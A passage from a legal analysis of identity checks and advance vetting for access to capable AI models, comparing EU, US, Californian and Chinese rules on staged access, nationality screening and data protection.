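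Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech. Even if other courts agreed, users might still have a right to receive information, as the addressees in *Lamont* did.

### Rules that support approval in advance

The EU's **code of practice for general-purpose AI**, published in July 2025, contains the clearest official support for staged access. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists safeguards that a developer can choose from. These include filtering requests and answers, and staging access to a model, for example by limiting API access to vetted users and widening it as evidence from real use comes in.

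The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2026. The code doesn't require vetting or say how to vet people, so a company could satisfy it with a list of trusted institutions and never collect passports. If the company does collect them, the GDPR still applies, but collecting them is much easier to justify if the check is limited to applicants for one dangerous capability.

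The United States has reached a similar result with less formal tools. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government may examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer notes that it expressly creates no licensing requirement. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Companies can't easily plan vetting programs around standards they haven't seen, and rejected applicants can't tell whether the company or the government turned them down.

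California's legislature has considered customer checks for AI, but only for those who rent large amounts of computing power. SB 1047 would have required operators of big computing clusters to identify these customers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans but not to identify users.

### When a check asks about nationality

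The June order made nationality decisive, while discrimination law often requires companies to ignore it. Most published guidance on this conflict concerns employees. Ogletree's *U.S. Department of Justice Issues Employer Guidance on Avoiding Discrimination* explains that employers complying with export controls still must not discriminate by citizenship or national origin in hiring and firing. They may need to know an employee's status to find out whether they need a licence, but they can't stop hiring foreigners. Orrick's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying with US Export Control Laws* (2023) warns employers not to treat every noncitizen as a foreign person, because export law counts permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum as "U.S. persons".

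California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, forbids businesses to discriminate against customers by citizenship or immigration status under its Unruh Civil Rights Act. The act makes an exception for checks of immigration status that federal law requires. While the June order was in force, Anthropic could have relied on that exception to admit only people who proved they were US persons. A provider that excluded foreigners only as a precaution would be in a much weaker legal position. Federal civil rights law also guarantees equal rights to make contracts, but courts disagree about whether this forbids private companies to discriminate against noncitizens.

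The EU's geo-blocking regulation stops online businesses from turning away EU customers because of their nationality or country of residence. It makes an exception for sales prohibited by EU or national law, but a US order doesn't qualify. A provider that kept serving Americans in Berlin while cutting off their German neighbours could therefore face a complaint, even if it was obeying a US order. Switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did, avoids that problem but leaves every user without the model.

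A provider can reduce these risks by asking about nationality only when a law makes it relevant. If it records nationality for every new account, it has to protect that information and may have to prove that it never influenced an unrelated decision. Just Security describes a fairer test from US arms-export rules, which in some circumstances let a company screen its staff for substantial contacts with particular countries, such as regular travel or business ties, instead of rejecting people by nationality alone. However, only advance approval leaves enough time for this kind of inquiry.

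The table summarises the position in December 2026.

| Timing | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signup check | No general duty for AI services. The GUARD Act would require age checks for every chatbot account. Free-speech law limits what governments can impose. | No general duty. Data minimisation makes it hard to justify identifying everyone, and face matching usually needs explicit consent. | Required for services that let users publish or send messages, often through a registered phone number. |
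| Request-time check | Providers may choose it. Illinois requires a written release before a face scan. An export order can suddenly require a nationality check. | Allowed if the check is necessary for the request. Easier to justify than identifying everyone. | Allowed in addition to real-name registration. Face recognition can't be the only method if another would work. |
| Advance approval | Allowed, and sometimes requested by the government. Discrimination law limits selection by nationality. | The code of practice lists access for vetted users as a possible safeguard. The GDPR covers the documents collected. | No general scheme for vetting users. Many public AI services must register with regulators instead. |
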